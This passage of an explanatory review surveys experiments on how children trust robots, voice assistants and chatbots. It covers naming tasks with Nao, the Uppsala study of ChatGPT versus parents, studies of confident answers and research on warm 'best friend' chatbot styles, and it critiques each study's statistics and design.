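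A sample of a few dozen children is too small to distinguish 53% from an even split. If the child stops making allowances for people by age five, her 70% falls to 50% and the middle row rises to 62%, which fits the five-year-olds' preference for the accurate robot. Young children lose trust in a robot that makes mistakes but lose rather little in a person who does, so it matters a great deal which informant the researchers make unreliable.

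The bottom row doesn't fit the others. Perhaps when two informants have equally good records, children choose the more interesting one, and they find a robot on a screen more interesting than a stranger. Even a slight attraction to the robot would then show up when children had to choose between the two. It wouldn't show up in Li and Yow's single-informant test, where accurate robots and accurate adults did equally well. PsyPost suggests that novelty may explain the preference, in which case it should fade as robots become familiar.

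Video could also be part of the reason. A robot on a screen is unlikely to frighten a child, whereas Geiskkovitch and colleagues, who used live robots, excluded two of their 21 recruits for being too shy to interact with the robots, one for being afraid of them and a fourth for not following the task. But the medium can't explain everything, since young children favoured the accurate one of two robots both on video and in person.

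### What the robot looks like and whether it seems to think

Baumann and colleagues repeated their experiment with new children, replacing Nao with Cozmo, a small robot shaped like a truck. Three-year-olds again split evenly, and five-year-olds again preferred the robot. A human shape therefore doesn't seem necessary for a child to learn from a robot. Both robots spoke, however, so their voices may have helped. The experiments with gesturing robots suggest that five-year-olds can also learn from a robot that doesn't speak.

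Five-year-olds also don't need to think the robot is alive to learn from it. Those who learned from Nao correctly said that it had mechanical insides, while three-year-olds were as likely to say its insides were biological as mechanical.

The evidence on perceived agency is less consistent. Brink and Wellman found that three-year-olds relied more on a robot's accuracy if they thought it had a mind. In *Living in a digital ecology*, beliefs about agency explained differences in how much preschoolers trusted voice assistants and people, but the researchers reported no such link for robots. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) also found no such link in children aged four to seven.

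Age may be part of the explanation, but so may the meaning of "agency". BOLD's *The social robot teacher*, which covered Brink's work before it was published, describes agency as the robot's "ability to think, make decisions, or know things". Flanagan and colleagues asked about these abilities separately. Believing the robot could think, or tell good from bad, made no difference to children's trust, but believing it knew the answers to a lot of questions did. If Brink's three-year-olds were responding mainly to the "know things" part, the two results are compatible, and the apparent effect of having a mind was closer to an effect of seeming well informed.

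These findings rest on what children already believed about the robot. That is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the belief, because children who believe a robot thinks may simply be more trusting in general. Researchers have told children that a robot thinks or feels, but mostly to see whether the children would treat it as a friend.

Children can also follow a robot's lead even when they think it has less of a mind than a person. In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) asked 94 Italian children aged three, five, seven and nine what a person and the robot Nao could each perceive, feel, want, imagine and know. All four age groups said the robot could perceive less than the person, and the nine-year-olds rated it lower on all five abilities. Yet when the children played a game with both partners, they followed the robot about as readily as the person.

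### Losing trust and winning it back

That game shows how trust in a robot rises and falls over many rounds. The child and a partner, either Nao or an adult, sat at a table while a second adult hid a doll under one of two boxes. Neither could see which box. The partner always guessed first, then the child. The game had three phases, each with up to ten rounds.

1. The partner guesses correctly. Once the child has copied its guess three times in a row, the researchers count her as trusting it, and the phase ends.
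2. The partner guesses wrongly. Once the child has chosen the other box three times in a row, they count her trust as lost.
3. The partner guesses correctly again, until the child has copied it three times in a row.

The score is the number of rounds before each run of three begins. A child who copies the partner from the start scores zero in the first phase, and one who starts copying in the third round scores two.

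Children took about 1.2 rounds longer to start copying their partner in the third phase than in the first, whether that partner was a robot or a person. Trust therefore seems to take longer to rebuild than to form. But no group of children played without the losing phase, so boredom or a wish to try something different could explain some of the delay.

A child can also be scored as "acquiring trust" by chance. A child who ignores the partner and picks boxes at random will match its guess half the time. Of the 1,024 equally likely ways that ten rounds could go, 520 include three matches in a row, so this child has a 51% chance of meeting the criterion. Researchers can use the game to compare groups of children, but one child's result is weak evidence of whether that child trusts the partner.

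Three-year-olds followed both partners more readily than older children did. Across the whole sample, children who understood that people can hold false beliefs followed less readily, probably because they realised that the partner hadn't seen the doll either and was only guessing. Their caution was reasonable but didn't help them, since copying a guess is no worse than guessing. For the same reason, the game can't show whether the three-year-olds overtrusted the robot.

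Di Dio and colleagues also report that three-year-olds tended to trust the person more and seven-year-olds the robot more. This difference appeared only after they adjusted statistically for children's understanding of false beliefs. Nearly all the seven-year-olds had that understanding, so there was almost no variation to adjust for at that age. The three-year-olds' preference for the person, 1.04 rounds with a standard error of 0.67, is too uncertain to count as evidence of a difference.

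The evidence linking trust to how securely children were attached to their parents is even weaker. Nine of the 120 correlations in the published table are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about six.

Each round mattered more in Flanagan and colleagues' experiment because the partner appeared to know something. Over Zoom, 168 children aged four to seven played a word game with a video of either the robot Nao or a young woman. The partner suggested one of three names for a strange object, the child chose a name, and the screen showed who was right. The partner was right for four rounds and then wrong for four. After each wrong answer, the partner admitted making a mistake, admitted it and apologised, or pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one".

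The table gives the share of children who took the partner's suggestion at different points. Guessing would give 33%.

| Round | Mistakes the child had seen | Children who followed the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, and no right answers either | 61–62% |
| 6 | One | 57–68% |
| 7 | Two | 25–43%, but 7% if a woman had gloated |
| 8 | Three | 18–25%, but 11% if a woman had gloated |

Children initially trusted an unfamiliar robot, just as they trusted an unfamiliar woman. They mostly overlooked one mistake from a partner that had been accurate until then, which is sensible, but stopped trusting it after two. Overall, whether the partner was a robot or a person made no difference.

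Before the first mistake could have any effect, the odds that a child would follow the partner fell by about a quarter with each additional year of age. Older children were also less trusting than the 168 adults who played the same game. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have started school take a word game more seriously, because adults now judge them on how well they read and write.

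The older children, aged six and seven, made one exception. They trusted an apologetic robot more than a woman who apologised in the same words, even though both kept giving wrong answers. Flanagan and colleagues think that children of this age may see a person's apology as good manners but a robot's as sincere. If the finding is right, a manufacturer could slow a child's loss of trust by adding an apology to the robot's script, without making the robot more accurate.

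This finding needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it, though. Only 28 children across all ages met the apologetic robot, and the researchers used a different analysis from the one they had registered in advance. The odds of following the apologetic robot were about 3.3 times those of following the apologetic woman, but the margin of error runs from 1.1 to 10.2.

Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that designers might program some robots to make occasional mistakes, so that children don't trust them too much. The word game gives some reason to doubt this would work, because most children kept following the partner after a single error. Two errors in a row did reduce their trust, but the children learned immediately that the answers were wrong, which seldom happens outside a laboratory.

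### Twenty studies pooled

*A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 studies in which children, about eight years old on average, met a robot in person. It excludes video experiments, and its search ended in January 2020, so it includes only one of the experiments above, the one with Casey and Taylor. It distinguishes social trust from *competency trust*, which is how capable or reliable the child thinks the robot is. Competency trust is close to epistemic trust.

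The researchers compared very different studies by labelling one condition in each as more robot-like and the other as more human-like. The human-like condition might be a real person, a livelier robot or a more human body. The table shows the average effect of the human-like condition in standard deviations, with a plus sign where it increased trust or liking.

| Outcome | Effect of the human-like condition | Reliably different from zero |
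|---|---|---|
| Competency trust, analysed alone | +0.17 | No |
| Competency trust, analysed together with social trust | −0.26 | Yes |
| Social trust | +0.18 | No |
| Liking and friendship | −0.54 | Yes |

The first two rows summarise the same kind of trust, but the effect changes sign when the analysts add another outcome to the statistical model. Stower and colleagues describe the negative result as tentative evidence that human-like robots seem less competent, perhaps because they raise expectations and then disappoint them. That idea is reasonable, but a result that depends this much on the model is a poor basis for designing a robot.

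The effect of human-likeness remains unclear even when body and behaviour are analysed separately. More human-like behaviour was associated with lower competency trust (by 0.31 standard deviations), but this effect was reliable only in the joint analysis. Human-like behaviour had no reliable effect on social trust. A more human-like body had no reliable effect on competency trust, and none of the pooled studies tested its effect on social trust. Children liked the more robot-like body better, by more than one standard deviation, but that figure comes from a single measurement.

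One analysis pooled three measurements and found that children trusted a robot much more if it had made mistakes, by 1.8 standard deviations. The joint analysis shrank this estimate to an unreliable 0.2. The pooled figure is probably a product of the method, since only two of the studies of robot errors measured trust, and neither found that children in general trust a faulty robot more. In the Casey and Taylor experiment, children sided with the accurate robot or showed no clear preference. In the study by Weiss and colleagues, a robot in an Austrian shopping mall gave hints to people aged 6 to 17 during a game, and lost credibility when a hint turned out to be wrong.

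These studies were also far too small to reliably detect the effects they tested for. If the true effect on social trust is 0.18 standard deviations, a randomly chosen child in the human-like condition would show more trust than one in the robot-like condition about 55% of the time. A study would need 491 children in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The average sample was 34, which gives a chance of about 11%, and a study that did detect the effect would almost certainly exaggerate it. Finding no difference between two robots, or between a robot and a person, is therefore weak evidence that children treat them alike.

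### Long relationships and bad intentions

Half of the interactions in the pooled studies lasted less than about 17 minutes, and only two of the 20 studies brought children back to the robot several times, one with children aged four to seven and the other with children aged eight and nine. The naming experiments are shorter still, and all of them use a robot the children don't know. With people, familiarity matters most at the age when children judge robots most harshly. Three-year-olds hardly lowered their trust in their own teacher after watching her get four names wrong. They might be just as forgiving of a robot they had kept in their bedroom for a year, and experiments with an unfamiliar Nao can't rule that out.

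We also learn little from naming tasks about how children respond to a robot that means harm, because the robot has nothing to gain by calling a ball a book. Children seem to see its errors as unintentional. In the experiment by Stower, Kappas and Sommer, children aged three to six identified an unreliable person as acting on purpose, but not an unreliable robot. Children are usually right to treat a robot's mistakes as malfunctions, and doing so is enough to make them stop believing a broken robot. But it wouldn't make them suspicious of a robot that worked perfectly and steered them towards its maker's products.

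Of these experiments, the word game with the gloating partner comes closest to testing bad intent. Children aged four to seven abandoned the gloating partner sooner than one that had made honest mistakes. After two wrong answers, only two of the 28 children who had played with the gloating woman still took her suggestion, compared with at least seven of the 28 who had played with the gloating robot, about as many as would choose it by guessing. The researchers found no reliable overall difference between the woman and the robot, so this is only a hint that children take spite less seriously from a machine. The test was also easy, since the robot announced what it had done, which a robot built to mislead would have no reason to do.

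## Experiments with voice assistants and chatbots

Voice assistants and chatbots seldom misname familiar objects, such as a ball, so most experiments with them examine which questions children take to a machine and which to a person. By seven or eight, children tend to trust the machine with facts and a person with private matters. It is less clear where they take questions about what other people think and feel. Older voice assistants could hardly answer these questions, but chatbots can.

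### Facts and private matters

In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) had 40 children aged four and five and 40 aged seven and eight listen to a person and a voice assistant that was new to them answer several kinds of question. The older children trusted the assistant for facts more than the younger ones did, and trusted the person more for personal information about the experimenter.

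The same two psychologists had presented findings on these age groups at a conference a year earlier, in *Is the Device Always Right?* (2021). They reported that the younger children believed the assistant even about the researcher's personal life, and thought of it as more like a human than the older children did. Their trust looks like overtrust, because an ordinary voice assistant has no way of knowing such things about a stranger. Both tendencies fade with age, so the children did not necessarily trust the device because they thought of it as a person.

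Studies disagree about whether preschoolers prefer to get facts from people or from technology. *Children’s Trust in Technological and Human Informants* reports that four-year-olds preferred to seek information from a person, and that five-year-olds were starting to prefer the technology. But *3- to 6-Year-Old Children’s Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that children trusted voice assistants more than people. Six-year-olds trusted the assistants more than four- and five-year-olds did, and adults trusted them more still. Both children and adults were more inclined to ask the assistant about nature than about social matters.

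*How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, the largest of these studies, also found that children preferred the machine. In it, 143 children aged four to six chose between a voice assistant and another child, and 167 more chose between a voice assistant and a teacher. For each of five science topics, the experimenter asked which informant the child would ask, read out an explanation from each, and asked whose explanation the child liked.

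One informant always gave a real explanation, such as that fish take in water through their gills and absorb the oxygen. The other gave circular explanations, such as that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land. The children preferred to ask the assistant rather than the other child or the teacher, and they also preferred its explanations. They mostly called the assistant's explanations good even when they were circular, but they were divided on whether a teacher's circular explanations were good.

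The researchers' second experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that children seem to ignore the quality of a voice assistant's explanations. Children were more likely to side with the assistant when it gave the real explanations than when the teacher did. When the teacher gave them, children were evenly split on which of the two was better at answering science questions, instead of favoring the assistant. So the quality of the explanations did make a difference, but the teacher's better explanations only canceled out the assistant's initial advantage.

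Some of that advantage came from the design. The assistant was the one the child knew best, while the teacher was a generic picture. The experimenter also asked which explanation the child liked, which isn't quite the same as asking which one she believed. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which about 30 children aged five and six preferred to ask an Amazon Echo about obscure animals but accepted its answers no more often than a person's.

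The effect of age seems to depend on who the alternative is. Six-year-olds leaned towards the teacher more than four-year-olds did, but the two age groups didn't differ when the alternative was another child. Most four-year-olds haven't started school, so they have had little chance to learn that teachers know things.

### ChatGPT or a parent

The Uppsala experiment was meant to make children choose between a machine and somebody they loved, which none of the children above had to do. Kim Astor, Katja Kallin, Adam Ström and Gustaf Gredebäck published it in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026. The following figures come from a detailed account of it in SmarterArticles.

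Each of the 70 children first chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes and saw a short demonstration of what it could do. The 21 questions followed: seven about facts, seven about the child's own life and seven about reading other people. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to answer in a way that suited the child's age and asked parents to answer as they normally would. They muted the microphones between turns so that a parent couldn't hear the child choose the iPad.

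The researchers preregistered their predictions that children would choose the parent for personal questions and ChatGPT for facts. They made no prediction for questions about understanding other people, because children might think that only a person can explain feelings or that such questions have correct answers, as factual questions do.

There were seven questions of each kind. A child's score for each kind is the number of questions the child chose to ask ChatGPT minus the number they chose to ask the parent, so it runs from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to +7, for a child who always chose ChatGPT. The table gives the average scores and the question counts they correspond to.

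| Kind of question | Six-year-olds: score, questions put to ChatGPT | Eight-year-olds: score, questions put to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2.23, or 4.6 of 7 | 2.09, or 4.5 of 7 |
| Reading other people | 2.74, or 4.9 of 7 | 2.83, or 4.9 of 7 |
| The child's own life | −2.60, or 2.2 of 7 | −4.26, or 1.4 of 7 |

Children chose ChatGPT slightly more often for interpreting other people's behavior than for facts, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. More importantly, they didn't reserve questions about people for their parents. They seem to have treated why a classmate was silent as something to look up, like the distance to the moon. They still took roughly a third of each kind of question to their mother or father.

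This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that children would rather ask a voice assistant about nature than about social matters. But the Swedish children were older, and ChatGPT can discuss a friend's odd behaviour at length, which the voice assistants of a few years ago could not. Children may have noticed which topics each machine handles well.

The children had just spent five minutes with ChatGPT, and the fun of a new toy may have raised its score on all three kinds of question. Novelty can't explain everything, because a child who only wanted to hear the iPad talk would have chosen it for personal questions too. Children also heard an answer from whichever source they chose, so those who enjoyed ChatGPT's first few answers had a reason to choose it again.

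The bottom row shows the clearest sign of overtrust. Six-year-olds chose ChatGPT to answer roughly two of the seven questions about themselves, although it had no record of their early lives. Some may have been testing it, but nobody asked the children to explain their choices. Eight-year-olds did this less, but the researchers tested the two ages in separate waves, so something other than age could explain the difference.

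Most of the children (82%) said that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The figure was 94% among the eight-year-olds, which implies about 70% among the six-year-olds. Yet when asked who knows the most about things, 51% of the children named the AI, 23% named their parents, and 26% said the AI and their parents know the same amount. Only one eight-year-old named a parent, so nearly all the children who did were six.

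Astor and colleagues call it a "developmental paradox" that older children trusted the AI more relative to their parents even though they were more aware that it could be wrong. The children expressed this growing trust when they said who knows most, but they didn't act on it. Eight-year-olds took no more factual questions to ChatGPT than six-year-olds did, and they took fewer questions about themselves to it.

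A child can also reasonably choose a source that she knows makes mistakes. If she thinks that ChatGPT is right about nine facts in ten and her father about eight in ten, she should ask ChatGPT every time and still say that it can be wrong. The researchers' question doesn't distinguish her from a child who thinks that ChatGPT makes one mistake a year, because both would answer yes. A child's awareness that a chatbot can err is therefore weak evidence that she will doubt any particular answer.

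One child in the study said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." This is a sensible rule, but it works less well for questions about people the child's mother has met and ChatGPT has not, such as the classmate who stares without speaking.

The study tested one chatbot with a small sample from one Swedish university city. It also measured only whom children asked, and people don't always ask the source they trust most. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children’s learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, show how much the source children choose can differ from the one they trust most. They asked 123 fourth and fifth graders (roughly nine to eleven years old) to imagine having to learn about a topic and present it. One topic was how earthquakes form, which about half of the children could partly explain. The other was "blickets", a made-up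 word that almost none of them recognised.

In 74% of their answers, the pupils chose what the researchers call platforms, which include printed books as well as digital sources such as Google. But they rated people as more trustworthy and expected to enjoy learning from them more. If Swedish six-year-olds are similar, some of those who chose ChatGPT may have trusted their parents more but chose it for another reason, such as speed or not wanting to bother anybody.

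Pupils chose platforms about 80% of the time for earthquakes and about two-thirds of the time for blickets, a word they didn't know. The researchers had expected the opposite. Of the 31 pupils who changed source between topics, 23 chose a platform for earthquakes and a person for blickets, and only eight did the reverse. Perhaps children who know nothing about a subject want somebody who can help them work out what to ask. The assignments were imaginary, however, and pupils may choose differently for real homework.

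### What children think they are talking to

A child who asks a voice assistant its favourite colour may believe it has one, or may be playing. Researchers have tried to tell the difference by comparing how children behave with machines and with people in the same situation.

Xu, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?*, had 119 children aged four to eight make up a story with a partner. Each child's partner was either a generative chatbot speaking through a loudspeaker, a person in the room, or a person out of sight who also spoke through a loudspeaker. Including the hidden person made it possible to tell whether children responded to the chatbot differently because it was a machine or only because it had no face.

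Children clearly distinguished the chatbot from the person they could see, in how they talked to each and what they thought of them. The differences between the chatbot and the hidden person were subtler. Children judged how human an unseen partner was by its words and tone of voice, but appearance mattered more when they could see the partner.

Children of this age have some ability to tell machines from people, but much of what they rely on is visual. When a chatbot talks through a speaker, they can judge it only by its words and voice, and companies are making both more human. As the imitation improves, four-year-olds will have fewer clues that they are talking to a machine. However, Xu and colleagues tested how children perceived their conversation partner, not whether they trusted it, and a child who thinks her partner is somewhat human may still not believe what it tells her.

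Children can also be wrong about what kind of mind a machine has. Two smart speakers may draw on the same account, in which case something said to one is available to both. Researchers tested whether people understand this with a variant of false-belief tests like the crayon-box test. Adults understood that two conversational devices, unlike two people, may share the same "belief". Children aged three to eight treated the devices like people, and by age five they expected each device to have its own beliefs.

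Five-year-olds were applying a rule that works for people to smart speakers, where it doesn't. A child who makes this mistake may tell the speaker in her bedroom something she wouldn't tell the one in the kitchen. Remembering which speaker has been right before wouldn't correct her, because her mistake is about who is listening.

### Machines that sound certain

Young children tend to believe people who sound sure of themselves, and a machine can sound sure about anything. To test directly whether children also tend to believe machines that sound sure, researchers would have two chatbots give equally informative answers, one saying "It's a lanternfish" and the other "I think it might be a lanternfish". The closest existing experiment compares an exact answer with no answer.

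In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?* (2025), Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues showed 124 children aged five to twelve pictures of smart speakers in pairs. When asked a question, one speaker gave an exact answer, while the other replied that it did not know, because nobody could answer that question precisely. The child then picked the better speaker. Some questions could be answered precisely, such as how many keys a piano has, but others could not, such as how many blades of grass sprouted in New York state last year, to which the exact speaker gave an eighteen-digit number.

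When a question had an answer, children of all ages mostly chose the speaker that gave it. They chose the speaker that said it didn't know less than a quarter of the time. When a question had no answer, younger children still tended to prefer the speaker that gave an exact one. By age eight, most children preferred a speaker that admitted ignorance about the future, for example about which boys' name would be most popular in three years. They did not consistently do so for numbers that are impossible to know until age ten. The children's parents also took the test, and treated these two kinds of question alike.

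Children accept "I don't know" from people at about the same age overall as they do from machines, but in a different order. In the earlier experiments with human experts, by Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil, children accepted it sooner for impossible numbers and later for predictions. The researchers suggest that children expect a machine to be as bad as a person at predicting the future but extremely good at counting. This is a reasonable theory of computers, but it leads a child to believe a machine that claims to know the number of blades of grass.

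Children may rate a machine above a person even at answering questions about the future. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025), in *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions*, studied 164 children aged seven to ten. The children thought questions about the future were harder than those about the past or present, but still expected Google's search engine to answer them better than a person would.

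Experience with smart speakers may not help children judge which answers to trust. Girouard-Hallam and Williams-Gant's team report that children familiar with voice assistants were more likely to prefer exact answers to impossible questions, especially at older ages. This would be worrying if true, but the paper gives two estimates for the effect and both lie outside their own margins of error, so its numbers can't all be right.

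The experiment also provides little evidence about tone, because the speaker that gave no answer said without hesitation that the question had no precise answer. Children who chose the other speaker may have been impressed by its certainty, or they may just have thought that some answer is better than none.

Voice assistants often reply "I don't know" to questions about unicorns or the tooth fairy, and according to MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa*, this makes them seem less trustworthy to children. A company that wants to keep a six-year-old's attention therefore has some reason to make its product always give an answer.

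The chatbots children design also suggest what they think a trustworthy machine sounds like. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 115 pupils, from second grade to the end of high school, built 119 generative chatbots. A slider with three settings controlled how confident the chatbot sounded. On the lowest setting it began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", on the middle one it suggested checking, and on the highest it simply stated the answer. A transparency slider controlled how openly it explained its limits. Both sliders started at 2, the middle setting.

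| Age of the builders | Chatbots | Average confidence setting | Average transparency setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10–13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14–18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Both younger groups chose significantly more confidence and less transparency than the oldest group. None of the children aged seven to nine chose the lowest confidence setting. They had all had the chance to see that a fluent chatbot can be wrong, because the researchers had secretly set the system to replace some replies with plausible errors when a child's instructions were vague.

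Ozturk and colleagues suggest that the younger pupils took sounding certain as a mark of trustworthiness, though some of them saw it differently. Pupils aged 10 to 13 built 34 hobby chatbots and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil, who understood that confidence and accuracy are different, turned the confidence of such a chatbot "way up" as part of the joke but left their study chatbot on medium so that it would accept correction.

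But jokes don't explain the whole difference. Among chatbots meant for schoolwork, those built by pupils aged 10 to 13 averaged 2.69 for confidence, compared with 2.13 for those built by the oldest group. The researchers warn against attributing this to age, because the youngest pupils built talking toys at a summer school, the middle group attended a two-day camp, and the oldest took a weekly course online. The comparison also counts each chatbot separately, although 24 pupils built the 58 chatbots in the middle row. Chatbots built by the same child tend to be alike, so the difference is less certain than it looks.

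One pupil called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy" because each did what it was meant to do, even though one was meant to give false answers. When a survey asks children whether they trust a chatbot, some may therefore say yes to mean that it works.

Ozturk and colleagues cite an experiment in which learners using generative chatbots often missed errors, but adopted wrong answers less often when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. They don't report the learners' ages, so the result may not apply to children. The result is compatible with young children's preference for a smart speaker that always has an answer, because accepting an answer and choosing a source are different decisions. Hearing a chatbot say "I'm not sure" might make a child more careful with that answer, but also less likely to ask that chatbot again.

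## Experiments on warmth and friendly behaviour

Experiments with children and teenagers show fairly clearly that they like a machine more when it is warm. There is much less evidence that warmth makes people believe a machine more, and most of it comes from adults. The difference matters because liking a machine may lead a child to spend more time with it, but believing it more makes the child easier to mislead.

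### A robot that thinks and a robot that feels

In *The Minds That Matter*, Anastasiia Crean and Arber Tasimi tested 287 American children aged six to nine in three studies. The children saw pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour, and an experimenter told them what each robot could do. The "Mind" robot could figure things out, remember things, make choices and talk. The "Heart" robot could feel happy, sad or loving, and knew what was nice and what was mean. The "Body" robot could feel hunger, pain, tiredness and sickness. A fourth robot could do none of these things.

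In the first two studies, children rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). The second study, with 96 children, was a stricter version of the first in which the experimenter also told the children what each robot could not do and checked that they had understood. The table gives the average ratings from the second study.

| Question | Mind robot | Heart robot | Body robot | Robot with no abilities |
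|---|---|---|---|---|
| How nice is it? | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 | 1.56 |
| How smart is it? | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| Would you like to learn from it? | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 0.99 |
| Would you like to be its friend? | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.27 |

Children thought the Heart robot was the nicest and the Mind robot the smartest, and they most wanted to learn from the Mind robot. They wanted to be friends with both about equally, so the ability to feel did not make a robot more appealing as a friend than the ability to think. Six-year-olds made fewer distinctions between the robots. Children rated the Heart robot as nicer than the Mind robot, and the Mind robot as smarter, only from about age seven.

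The third study tested whether such opinions affect whom children believe. Half of its 96 children took a two-informant test, in which two of the robots gave new objects different names. From about age seven and a half, children sided with the Mind robot over the Heart robot more often than chance. At that age they did so on roughly 63% of trials, and the odds rose by about half with each further year. That trend implies an even split at age six and nearly 80% at nine and a half.

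The other half of the children heard that the robots had put stickers, toys and cookies in a box for children who had none. They then chose which robot's example to follow. The children showed no preference between the Mind robot and the Heart robot at any age.

Comparing the Heart and Body robots is a better test of whether niceness alone makes a robot believable, because children thought the two were about equally smart but found the Heart robot nicer. Across both tasks, children chose the Heart robot over the Body robot 52% of the time. The published statistics imply a margin of error from about 47% to 58%, so niceness may have had a small effect here, but probably not a large one.

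The third study used the first study's looser descriptions and didn't check whether children had understood them, so some may have assumed that the Heart robot could also think. The Mind robot's abilities also included remembering and talking, which a robot needs to name things, so children may have picked it for those skills without having any view on whether feelings matter.

The sharing task is even harder to interpret. The experimenter never said how many stickers each robot had given, so children were agreeing to copy an unknown amount. Copying a donation is also different from telling a robot a secret, so the result provides little evidence about social trust.

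None of the robots in the study did anything friendly, which is the most important limit on applying its results to companion toys. Children heard that a robot could feel love, but it never smiled at them or asked about their day. The study shows that children from about seven and a half think a robot with feelings is not especially good at naming things, but they might still believe a toy that has been nice to them for months.

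### Reported trust and actual choices

Van Straten and colleagues (2022) tested friendly behaviour and found that children reported more trust in a robot that asked them questions about themselves. The researchers measured overall trust in the robot rather than belief in its claims, so the questions may have increased social trust without affecting epistemic trust. A two-informant experiment with a chatty robot and a reserved one could separate these two kinds of trust.

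Children can say they trust a robot and yet be less willing to follow its advice. In *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!*, Calvo-Barajas, Elgarf and colleagues (2021) studied children aged seven to nine at two schools in Lisbon and included 61 in the analysis. Each child played a game with EMYS, a robot head that moves its eyes and face to show emotions. They pretended to be locked in a spaceship and had to find the key. The robot suggested where to look, and some of its suggestions were wrong.

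In one version of the game, the spaceship was about to explode and the robot said it was scared. In the other, a gift was waiting for them and the robot said it was excited. Children liked the scared robot more, but the version they played had no direct effect on how much they trusted it. Across both versions, children who found the robot more likable and competent said they trusted it more but followed fewer of its suggestions.

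This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that liking a robot protects a child from bad advice. Children who enjoy exploring may both like the robot more and want to try their own ideas. Ignoring the robot wasn't necessarily a mistake either, because some of its suggestions led nowhere. But if trust ratings were a good substitute for measuring whether children act on a robot's advice, children who gave higher ratings should have followed the advice more often.

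Earlier experiments that Calvo-Barajas and colleagues cite also conflict. In one, children liked and trusted a robot more when it responded to what they did. In another, children found an unemotional robot more trustworthy than an emotional one. "Warm" may be too broad a description to predict much about trust. A robot that answers a child at the right moment shows that it has heard her, which is some evidence that it works properly, but a robot that says it is happy gives her no such evidence.

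### A "best friend" chatbot

The clearest evidence about chatbots comes from slightly older children. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) had 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot, in random order. The researchers had used GPT-4.5 to write both conversations in advance, so no child talked to a live chatbot.

In both conversations, a student's group had ignored their ideas for a project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to tell the group how that felt. The "best friend" version spoke in the first person, said "I care", and promised to be there "anytime". The transparent version pointed out that AI has no feelings and talked about research findings and what many students feel. The conversations were 175 and 179 words long.

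After each conversation, the young people rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. The last column of the table shows the gap between the styles divided by the typical spread of the ratings, which makes the five rows easier to compare.

| Rating | "Best friend" style | Transparent style | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.70 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.67 |
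| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.38 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.28 |

The friendly style increased liking more than twice as much as it increased trust. Since both chatbots gave much the same advice, the extra trust must have come mostly from how they spoke. But the experiment measured trust with a single question, on a scale from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust". Neither chatbot said anything false, so the experiment can't show whether teenagers would believe a friendly chatbot that was wrong.

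Transparency made the chatbot feel 0.79 points less close, and it probably also made the chatbot seem less helpful. Kim and colleagues conclude that it did not affect helpfulness, because the 0.41-point gap missed statistical significance in their main analysis (p = 0.082). But that gap is larger than the gap in trust that they count as real, and it was significant in four of their seven additional analyses.

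The main analysis adjusted for characteristics such as age, and its results changed a great deal depending on which characteristics the researchers included. A simpler test uses only the published averages and spreads. If each child's two ratings were unrelated, the standard error of the helpfulness gap would be about 0.09 points, less than a quarter of the gap itself. Children who rated one chatbot as helpful tended to rate the other as helpful too, which makes the standard error even smaller. Transparency therefore probably made the chatbot seem somewhat less helpful, although its average rating of 3.88 is still well above the middle of the scale.

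The experiment also can't show which part of the transparent style caused these losses. The chatbot admitted that it had no feelings, but it also used impersonal wording throughout, and a teenager may mind hearing about "many students" more than the admission. A chatbot that said warmly that it was a machine might reduce closeness less. Robot experiments cited by Kim and colleagues suggest that some loss would remain, since children trusted a robot less and felt less close to it when it acknowledged that it lacked human feelings.

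### Who wants a best friend

About 60% of the 284 young people picked the best-friend chatbot to talk to in real life, and 12% picked the transparent one. Another 17% liked both equally, and 10% wanted neither. When parents chose for their children, about 50% picked the best-friend chatbot and 27% picked the transparent one.

The question's wording may explain part of this difference between the generations. Young people chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", but the parents' form labelled one the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the other the honest "helper" chatbot. Some parents may have chosen the second because it was labelled "honest".

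Young people who preferred the best-friend chatbot had worse family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one. They also reported more stress and anxiety. Their friendships were worse than those of young people who liked both chatbots equally, but not reliably worse than those of the group that preferred the transparent one. Parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ reliably between the groups.

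The young people who preferred the best friend were fairly ordinary as a group, although Kim and colleagues describe them as socially and emotionally vulnerable. They averaged 51.3 on an anxiety scale where the reference population averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The group that preferred the transparent chatbot was more unusual, averaging 44.9, about half a standard deviation less anxious than the reference population. The family scores are closer to the researchers' description, at 46.6 for the first group and 51.9 for the second, but 46.6 is only a third of a standard deviation below average.

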